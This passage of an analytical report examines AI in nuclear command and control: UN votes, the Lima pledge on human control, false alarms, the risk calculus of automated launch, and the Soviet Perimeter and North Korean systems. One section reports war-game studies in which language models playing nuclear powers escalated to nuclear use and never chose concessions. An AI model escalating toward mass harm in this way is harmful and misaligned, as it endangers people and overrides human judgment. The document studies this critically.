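The American objections to a second resolution, on military AI in general, are a separate matter. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that text, which the Assembly adopted on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control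 over a critical technology. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the delegation also called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

Klare attributes the American vote against the nuclear resolution to the same outlook, which may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. France and Britain also voted against the nuclear resolution, though they neither opposed nor abstained on the general one. China, India and Pakistan abstained only on the nuclear resolution. The difficulty for these five governments seems to be UN scrutiny of nuclear command, not UN discussion of AI.

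### From the review conference to Shenzhen

The NPT review conference was the next large forum where governments could have agreed on stronger language. It ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the treaty's members reached no agreed conclusions on AI and nuclear command, or on anything else. The statements in the American, French and Russian national reports bind only those governments, and only politically.

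The General Assembly's First Committee debated military AI again in October 2026. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The article doesn't mention a new resolution on nuclear command systems. It says supporters of international rules are looking to the next summit on responsible military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027.

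In November 2026 another UN committee approved a Russian-sponsored AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that its drafters explicitly excluded military uses, so it is not a successor to resolution 80/23.

Shenzhen should have been a better forum than the UN for Russia, which had asked for a discussion among nuclear-armed states. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met there without anyone else, and they may have considered AI in the nuclear sphere. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three countries were discussing the issue and wanted an agreement to control the use of AI in this area. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed the story in Russian. According to these sources, the governments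 had spent several weeks negotiating the agenda and had already dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear disarmament from it.

Eight days later the three presidents issued a declaration that contained no agreement on AI. They may have failed to agree, or they may have left the matter for the dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised. The sources may also have exaggerated how serious the talks were. One report from anonymous officials isn't enough to tell which of these happened. But the outcome makes it harder to blame the forum alone, because a small meeting of nuclear powers produced even less on the subject than the General Assembly had.

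The promised dialogue could still take it up, but the presidents set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The recent record isn't encouraging either. According to Arms Control Today, the United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. This year their officials have met only quietly, on the sidelines of other gatherings, to discuss American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing.

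A three-way agreement would have been a real advance on Lima because it would have committed Russia to the same principle as the United States and China and given officials a shared text to interpret. The Lima sentence remains the only published wording on human control over nuclear use that Washington and Beijing have jointly agreed on.

### Has anyone broken the promise?

Since the Lima statement, no government has publicly admitted giving a machine the power to decide on a nuclear launch. Mishra and Reiner found AI already in use in command systems but did not describe it making launch decisions. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation is the most obvious exception to the general restraint, but it does not breach the promise because North Korea never made it. Automatic retaliation could also mean that officers follow standing orders, without any machine making the decision.

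The lack of a known breach offers little reassurance, because outsiders mostly can't expect to find one. Nuclear-armed states have been consistently reluctant to disclose details of their command systems, as RSIS notes. They also design those systems to be isolated and opaque, and nobody inspects them for compliance with the Lima statement. A system designed to launch only after the capital is destroyed would do nothing visible in peacetime, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a country had built one.

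The silence is weak evidence that the promise has held, since it is informative only to the extent that someone would have noticed a breach. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts out 90% confident that a state has kept its promise, which is odds of nine to one, and that a breach would become public only one time in ten. A state that keeps its promise never produces a genuine revelation of a breach, while a state that breaks it avoids one nine times in ten. Hearing nothing therefore multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, to ten to one, which raises the observer's confidence to about 91%. If breaches became public nine times in ten, the same silence would raise it to almost 99%.

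Some breaches are easier to notice than others. An automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists, so its owner has a reason to reveal it or hint at it. A government that has publicly promised human control would have to weigh this against the embarrassment. Governments have no such reason to reveal software that filters warnings or ranks strike options, and this software could greatly reduce human control over a decision without anyone announcing it.

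It is also unclear what would count as a breach. If a leader accepted the recommendation of decision-support software, the government could say that a human had decided, while a critic could say that the human had only agreed with the software. Better intelligence would not settle the dispute, because they would disagree about what control means rather than about the facts.

Even full compliance would not prove that the promise caused it. If Sullivan was right that the danger was long-term, states would probably have behaved the same way over the past two years without the Lima statement. The promise would be harder to keep if a government began to fear that its leaders or missiles would not survive a first strike, or to trust a machine's judgment more than its officers'.

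Resolution 80/23 would have helped a little with the lack of evidence. If nuclear-armed states published how they implement human control, outsiders could compare one country's account with another's and with what they learn from budgets, exercises and former officials. A government could still lie, but a detailed account would be easier to check than a single sentence about human control.

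## What would a state gain and lose by automating launch?

If a state would gain very little by letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, that could explain the lack of known breaches since 2024 even if the promise had no effect. People who see some use in automation think it could launch missiles faster, guarantee retaliation after the leaders are dead, or make nuclear threats more believable. A government has to weigh these benefits against the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Automated launch here means a system that, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without further human action. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines it the same way.

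### The minutes a machine would save

Knight-Boyle's figures for the American launch chain give a rough timeline. Once the president decides, staff need at least a minute to prepare the launch message and crews need about two more to fire land-based missiles. The president's last chance to order their launch therefore comes about three minutes before the enemy's warheads land. The timeline assumes that coastal radars would confirm a submarine-launched missile after five minutes, since its flight might last only 15.

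| Event (minutes after the enemy's launch) | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Radar confirms it | About 10 | About 5 (assumed) |
| Last useful order to land-based missiles | About 27 | About 12 |
| Warheads land | About 30 | About 15 |

People have about 17 minutes between radar confirmation and the last useful order if the attack comes from Russian territory, and about seven if it comes from a submarine close to the coast. Officers spend some of this time judging the warning and getting the president on the line, so the president might have less than ten minutes even in the slower attack. A machine that launched as soon as radar confirmed the attack would save all of the time after confirmation, while one that replaced only the president's choice would save less than ten minutes.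 A machine could save more time by launching on satellite data alone, but the government would then lose the second, independent source of evidence that protects it from a faulty sensor.

The saved minutes matter only if the president would otherwise miss the deadline. Missiles that leave their silos 26 minutes into an attack escape just as surely as missiles that leave after ten. In the half-hour attack, a president who wants to launch can probably do it in time. In the submarine attack, seven minutes may well be too short to find the president, explain the warning and get a decision, so a machine could launch land-based missiles that would otherwise be destroyed.

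But the United States would still have its submarines. Their missiles need about 15 minutes to be ready after an order arrives, so they could not launch before a missile fired from near the coast hit. They don't need to, because a president who lost every silo could still order retaliation an hour or a day later. The Pentagon likewise said in 2022 that US forces can absorb a first strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) points out that a state could also reduce the pressure to launch on warning by giving up its vulnerable silo-based missiles, but he takes no position on whether the United States should do this.

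The minutes matter more to a state with few weapons, or with weapons that an enemy can find. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) expect that states that feel strategically disadvantaged may accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions. But even these states could gain some time without automating launch. Lin suggests that AI might help resolve conflicting sensor signals faster. If it did that well, the person who decides would have more of the half hour left to do so.

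### The case for an American dead hand

In their 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they admitted that the idea might seem "unfathomable". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike, so an enemy might cripple the American command system before anyone could order retaliation.

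The risk that an attack could kill everyone able to order a launch is a better argument for automation than the short time leaders have to decide, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody is left to command them. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it believed that killing a few dozen people would prevent any response. A machine that would retaliate anyway would remove that temptation, and if it worked as intended, it would never have to launch.

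Some opponents object on moral grounds. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear systems but wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making", because accountable people must make the moral judgment. Lin thinks wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in decisions about nuclear weapons. Someone who favours a dead hand could reply that mercy weakens deterrence. After the capital is destroyed, a surviving officer might reasonably decide that killing millions of people in the enemy's cities would achieve nothing, and an attacker might count on that. Mercy could therefore lead to a better decision after an attack while making the attack slightly more likely.

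A practical objection is also that people can do most of this job. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system that inspired the proposal, passed authority to an officer in a bunker. The United States also has airborne command posts. Delegation has its own danger, since more people could launch without permission, but it leaves someone who can ask whether the attack really happened.

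A fully automatic system would offer an advantage only if the leaders, their successors and every officer with delegated authority were dead or cut off, while the machine's sensors, computers and radio links to the weapons still worked. It isn't obvious why a government that could build a machine to survive such an attack couldn't also protect a few officers.

A dead hand could require better evidence than a radar track before launching. If it launched only after detecting nuclear explosions on home soil and losing contact with the leadership, a faulty satellite alone would not trigger it. But a single terrorist nuclear bomb or an accidental nuclear explosion in the capital could produce both signs. The system would also have to identify which country to strike, which it could not do from those two signs alone.

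Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin may be an exception, depending on whether a leader who switches on the system they propose has already made that decision. The Lima statement leaves the same question open.

### Threats that are hard to withdraw

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because a country that carried it out would probably be destroyed in retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an automated launch system might work the same way, because a state that used one would have given up some of its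 ability to back down.

Three survey experiments in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance, tested this. Respondents read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one form of this threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this system was on.

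In the two public studies, each person read one form of the explicit threat. The members of parliament read both, in random order. The first study told respondents explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that statement from the later studies to make the test harder. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

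| Measure | First public study, September 2023 | Second public study, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher; 20% "strongly opposed", against 10.9% | Higher, not significant | Higher by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
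| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The politicians' answers are the most informative because politicians are closest to the people a real threat would have to frighten. They thought an automated launch barely more likely than one ordered by Putin, putting both at a little under 40%. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated launch, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that such an unusual threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

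Much of the overall effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first study, after the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either form. Support for defying the threat fell from 54% to 45%. A government could get this part of the benefit without automation. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the British public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

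The benefit would probably be smaller in reality. Respondents knew for certain that the automated system was on, but a real enemy would have trouble learning this. As Lin says of AI agreements in general, nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it. The enemy would also have good reason to suspect a secret off switch, because the threatening government would benefit from keeping one. Automating a threat helps only if the enemy believes the government can't call it off. If both governments automated their threats, neither could back down.

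Still, this possible gain complicates the view that automation has little military utility. A secure second strike makes a few extra minutes almost worthless, but it does not reduce the value of a believable threat. It may even make such a threat more valuable, because ordinary nuclear threats are least convincing when both countries are certain to be able to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz's results suggest that a state trying to seize territory might find some use for automated launch, although they do not recommend it and call the incentive among policymakers "somewhat limited".

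### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, an American warning computer showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training tape had ended up in the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded that the alarm was false. Lin believes an AI system designed to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for real. A realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce, so someone had to look outside that data to discover the mistake.

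In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused American command posts to display incoming missiles again. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers stood the forces down because the number of missiles on the screens kept changing without any pattern and the sensors had reported no launches.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from the Oko satellites. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false and did not report it to his superiors as a real attack. The system showed only five missiles, and he later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few.

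Whether a machine would have launched in any of the three cases depends on its instructions. A rule to launch whenever the main warning computer reported a large attack would have launched in 1979, and might have in 1980. A rule that also required a direct report from two separate kinds of sensor would probably not have launched in either year. In 1983, a rule that ignored small attacks would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Both checks, comparing two sensors and counting missiles, are easy to automate.

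But these safeguards are easier to write after a false alarm than before it, and a fixed rule can apply only the checks that somebody thought of in advance. Engineers would have had to foresee a training tape in a live computer, a chip that produced random numbers, and satellites that registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. The officers only had to notice that something about the warning made no sense and find another way to check it.

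The three alarms don't show that people are reliable, either. They are famous because people got them right, and another officer in Petrov's place might have reported an attack. Others would still have had to agree before the Soviet Union launched, but they would have had little time and would have been acting on his mistaken report. People also judge alarms less well when they trust the machine too much. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that this automation bias could lead the next officer in Petrov's position to accept the computer's warning.

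### When would automatic launch pay?

A simple calculation shows why false alarms matter so much. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000, or about one every 27 years. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

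0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

So an alarm is real only about 1% of the time, even though the system almost never misses an attack. Real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms that nearly every alarm is false. If the weapons launched automatically on every alarm, the chance of launching by mistake in a year would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^365 ≈ 0.036

That is about 3.6% a year, or about 31% over ten years. One false alarm every 27 years isn't an especially pessimistic assumption, since the United States and the Soviet Union had three famous ones between them in less than four years.

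Whether automatic launch is worth this risk depends on what the state gains when the alarm is real. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real. Let B be the added benefit of launching automatically in a real attack, compared with leaving the decision to people, and let C be the harm of launching by mistake. The expected gain is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. The gain is larger only if:

p > C / (B + C)

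If p is about 1%, B would have to be roughly 100 times as large as C. That seems implausible, because a mistaken launch would probably cause a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. In a real attack, the war has already begun, and automation can only change how the country responds.

A secure second strike makes B even smaller, because most of the retaliation would happen anyway. Suppose that retaliating after a real attack is worth 100 units, a mistaken launch does 100 units of harm, and the automatic system retaliates successfully 99% of the time. The table below shows how B depends on the chance that people would have retaliated successfully without the system.

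| Chance that people would retaliate anyway | Added benefit B | How likely the alarm must be real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | More than about 50% |
| 50% | 49 | More than about 67% |
| 95% | 4 | More than about 96% |

This calculation starts when an alarm sounds, by which time deterrence has either worked or failed. It therefore leaves out the main purpose of a dead hand, which is to prevent the attack. But with these numbers, automatic launch would increase the total risk even if it prevented every real attack, because it would remove a yearly risk of about 0.04% and add one of about 3.6%.

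The result depends on the assumptions and changes most in a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000 while false alarms stayed as rare as before, an alarm would be real about 91% of the time. That would be enough to justify automatic launch for a state whose people would manage to retaliate only half the time, but not for one with a 95% chance of retaliating. So a government with vulnerable forces might reject automatic launch in peacetime but want to switch it on when it most feared an attack. That would also be a bad time to trust the sensors, because both militaries would be moving their forces and running at high alert. If false alarms also became ten times as likely, an alarm would be real only about half the time.

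Human review does not eliminate the risk. If people wrongly acted on one false alarm in 100, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch in the peacetime example would still be about 0.04%. Saltini and Pan think governments should work with such probabilities, as regulators of nuclear power stations do. They propose that states agree on a maximum yearly chance of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million, and estimate the risk with event trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as an AI system reporting missiles that do not exist, and multiplies the chances that each later safeguard fails.

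With the false-alarm rate in the example, the safeguards together could fail at most about once in 360,000 alarms. If automatic cross-checks missed one false alarm in 1,000, people could wrongly act on at most one in 360 of those that got through. Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop gives false comfort because it guarantees no particular level of safety. They have a point, since a tired officer who approves whatever the computer recommends would satisfy the promise.

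Nobody could confirm that a system met their limit, though. Showing this from experience alone, with ordinary statistical confidence, would take around 30 million accident-free years. Governments would have to rely on estimates of how often each safeguard fails, and Saltini and Pan concede that such estimates are weak where they concern people and organisations. A ban on automatic launch is cruder, but it does not depend on these estimates being right.

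### Would AI make fewer mistakes?

The greatest potential benefit of automating launch is fewer false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz describe researchers who think AI could achieve this because it can process far more sensor data in a short time than people can. In the worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million a day would mean that about 91% of alarms were real.

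An automated launch system would be very hard to train, and it would be very hard to show that it worked. With no real attacks to learn from, engineers would have to use simulated ones. This could make it more likely that the mistake of 1979, when a training tape was taken for a real attack, would recur, because a system trained on simulations would have learned to recognise such a tape as an attack. Engineers could also train the system on past false alarms, but there are only a few, and each had a different cause.

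The people who choose a system's data can also pass on their own fears to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials selected information for it that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, in which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

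Automation would also give hackers more to gain. Someone who feeds false warnings into a system run by people still has to deceive the officers and the president, whereas with automatic launch they only have to deceive the computer. A third country could try to start a war between two of its enemies this way. An enemy planning a first strike could instead try to switch the system off, which would defeat the purpose of a dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz note that disconnecting the computers from the internet would not fully solve this, since the Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility whose systems were also offline.

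War games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues suggest how dangerous it might be for a state to have an automated launch system that an enemy could hack. The players were military officers, officials and academics from several countries, and many of those who could hack the opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. These were games, and the opponent's system was not necessarily automated, but they are some evidence that people become more willing to strike first when they believe they can disable an enemy's retaliation.

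### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in imaginary nuclear crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early war game in which five models controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate suddenly, in some cases to nuclear use, even when the game began without a conflict.

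*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne reports that at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

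The 95% figure may include games in which players only threatened to use nuclear weapons. Payne gave each action a score hidden from the models and counted any score of 450 or more as nuclear use. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but two higher-scoring actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities or final warnings. By his account, a player made one of these threats before anyone had used a weapon only three times, so the figure may still be close. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the game then randomly escalated to simulate an accident.

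The rules also rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The most serious threats had little effect on territory until a player had crossed the threshold into nuclear use. One of the seven scenarios stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

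Other tests have produced very different rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

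*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game in which one country had nuclear weapons, the other could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the game. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the same model was among those that almost never chose nuclear use. The rules of the test evidently affect a model's choice more than any fixed attitude to nuclear weapons does.

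Small changes that should not matter also had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added to the English prompt an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37%. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. They had set the models to allow some randomness, which a designer could reduce. Even so, a military that requires its weapons never to launch without a valid order could hardly accept a system whose choice might depend on the language of its instructions.

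These results are a reason to be careful about asking a language model for advice in a crisis. They are much less relevant to an automatic launch system, which would probably be a detection program connected to a fixed rule, without an opponent to outwit or territory to win. Its safety would depend mostly on whether it could tell a real attack from a false alarm, which none of these experiments tested.

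## Which states have partly automated retaliation, and how far did they go?

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that connected sensors to fixed rules. It could send a launch order to missiles across the country after the leaders were dead, though former Soviet officials disagree about whether a person still had to act first. North Korean law calls for "automatic" retaliation, but this may only mean that officers have standing orders. The United States and Britain also feared an attack that would kill their leaders, but they relied on people to retaliate.

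### Why Soviet leaders wanted a dead hand

The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009), in an interview about his book *The Dead Hand*, that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe. Former Soviet officials gave much the same account in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department started night shifts so that somebody was always on duty.

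The United States tried to protect its nuclear forces by putting them on submarines, and the Soviet Union by making them mobile, but the command systems remained vulnerable (Podvig, 1994).

The Soviet military's main plan was to launch its missiles before an attacker's warheads landed. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, they would still have almost three minutes to spare, but they would be acting on a warning that might be false.

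Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, according to Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served in the missile forces and on the General Staff, the top military command (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Wired). A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter instead of launching at once. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and the country could still retaliate if it was real, even if the leader was dead. The sensors would only have to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which is much easier than judging whether a distant missile launch is real.

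The Soviet government never announced Perimeter, perhaps because the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if the enemy knew nothing about it. Still, Yarynich was describing a system from his own service and had some reason to make it sound prudent. Perimeter also gave the Soviet military another option without removing the more dangerous one of launching under attack.

### How Perimeter works

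Perimeter is off in peacetime. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. By Blair's account, the General Staff activates Perimeter in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station can then issue a launch order without hearing from the General Staff again.

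Sensors then monitor light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions. According to Thompson, the system follows a series of if/then rules. If someone has switched it on and the sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, it checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and there are no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because someone is presumably still alive to give an order. If the links are down, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

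Hoffman's book describes a similar procedure. A small crew in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground has to confirm that the leaders have given permission in advance, that contact with them is lost and that nuclear weapons have exploded. The crew launches the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, only if all three conditions are met.

The last part of the process is the most automated. Blair explains that a buried radio antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which record it and launch themselves. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which launch without any action by their crews. The United States had a similar rocket, but American crews would still have had to turn their keys.

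The Soviet military tested the process on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station sent a launch order to a command rocket in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable at the time.

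The accounts disagree most about the crew in the bunker. Blair wrote that a small team was needed only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Yarynich told Thompson that the officer on duty could refuse to launch. Hoffman agrees with Yarynich, but his account is not fully independent because Yarynich was one of his sources.

The two versions may differ little in practice. An officer who has to carry out a mechanical procedure can still refuse, but refusing would take unusual independence. The officer would be alone or nearly alone underground, with a checklist to follow and strong evidence that the enemy had just destroyed the country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The officer would have better evidence of an attack than Stanislav Petrov had in 1983, but would have nobody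 left to ask for a second opinion.

### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers also designed a version that would not need the crew. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger to launch the command rockets automatically if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary responsible for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the missile-forces general, and Surikov said it "was never realized".

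Nine months earlier, Korobushin, the general who supposedly persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger, had told the same researchers that such a system was already in place. He said it would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone, without anyone pushing a button.

Korobushin may have been describing the command rockets, which existed, together with a trigger that was designed but never built. Hines and colleagues worked from notes rather than a recording, and their summary switches between what the system "would" do and what it "would have" done. Korobushin may also have wanted to impress an American visitor, since he had just explained why a US plan for limited nuclear strikes would have been futile. Or Surikov may have been right about his own design but unaware that the military had built another.

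The 1984 test showed that a radio station could launch a command rocket and that the rocket could launch a missile. But it did not expose the sensors to a nuclear explosion, so it could not show whether the system would have worked without a crew.

Surikov's account is probably closer to the truth. He was admitting that the military had rejected his own work, and people seldom invent such admissions. Hoffman and Yarynich also describe a system that needed a crew. But all of this is testimony from a few former insiders, most of it given years after the event, and no publicly available Soviet document records the decision.

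The reason for the decision is even less certain, because Surikov did not give one. Fear of an accident is an obvious possibility. When the American interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off the system, he said only that it was off and that the military would activate it only during a crisis. This is a weak safeguard for a fully automatic system, because it would not prevent an accidental launch during a crisis. A crew could notice that the ground had shaken without any flash or radiation, although a system that required all three signs before launching could also screen out an earthquake.

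A wish to keep control at the top may have mattered too, but it doesn't clearly favour either design. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders built the dead hand instead of giving officers launch authority in advance, because delegating that authority went against a political culture of centralised control. A leader who distrusts officers should prefer a machine, but if Yarynich is right, the Soviet leadership still chose to depend on a few officers in a bunker rather than on sensors alone.

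### Perimeter today

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. Blair reported in 1993 that the Russians were spending heavily to modernise it, and Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that upgrades were continuing. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, said in an interview reported by the news agency Interfax that Perimeter had been modernised, according to the translation in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. President Vladimir Putin urged officials in 2020 to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, but the remarks quoted by The Moscow Times (2020) were about those systems in general.

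In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to Perimeter during an argument with Donald Trump on social media. He told Trump to remember how dangerous the dead hand could be, and added mockingly that no such thing existed. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position in response. Medvedev's taunt shows that a senior Russian politician thought the system's reputation was worth using, which the Soviet government could not use while the system was secret. It does not show that the system works, or even that it is switched on.

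These statements leave it unclear whether an officer still has to act before the command rockets launch. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia claimed that human judgment plays a "decisive role". That would be true of the version Yarynich described, but it might also be true of a system that needs a person only to switch it on.

Perimeter also can't launch missiles that the enemy has already destroyed. Yesin said in the same interview that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of striking first. He evidently didn't think a modernised Perimeter was enough protection. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) also considered Russia's strategic forces vulnerable to a first strike, and argued that even a cut to about 500 warheads on high alert on each side would do little to change this.

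### What "automatically" means in North Korea

North Korea has a more acute version of the Soviet problem, because one man holds all the authority and his enemies openly plan to attack him. South Korea's "Kill Chain" strategy includes precision strikes on missile launchers and on the people who would order their use. Under a law North Korea passed in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a preset plan. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a way to deter a decapitation strike by showing that such a strike would not prevent retaliation.

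The wording sounds like Perimeter, but the law also provides for a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out the decision. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis from a website that specialises in North Korea, takes this as a sign that people are still involved. It suggests that Kim would most likely prepare an order in advance, perhaps as a recording, naming the missiles, launch sites and targets, for officers to transmit if he is dead or cut off. "Automatically" would then mean that officers do not wait for a new decision. No public evidence shows that North Korea has connected sensors to its missiles.

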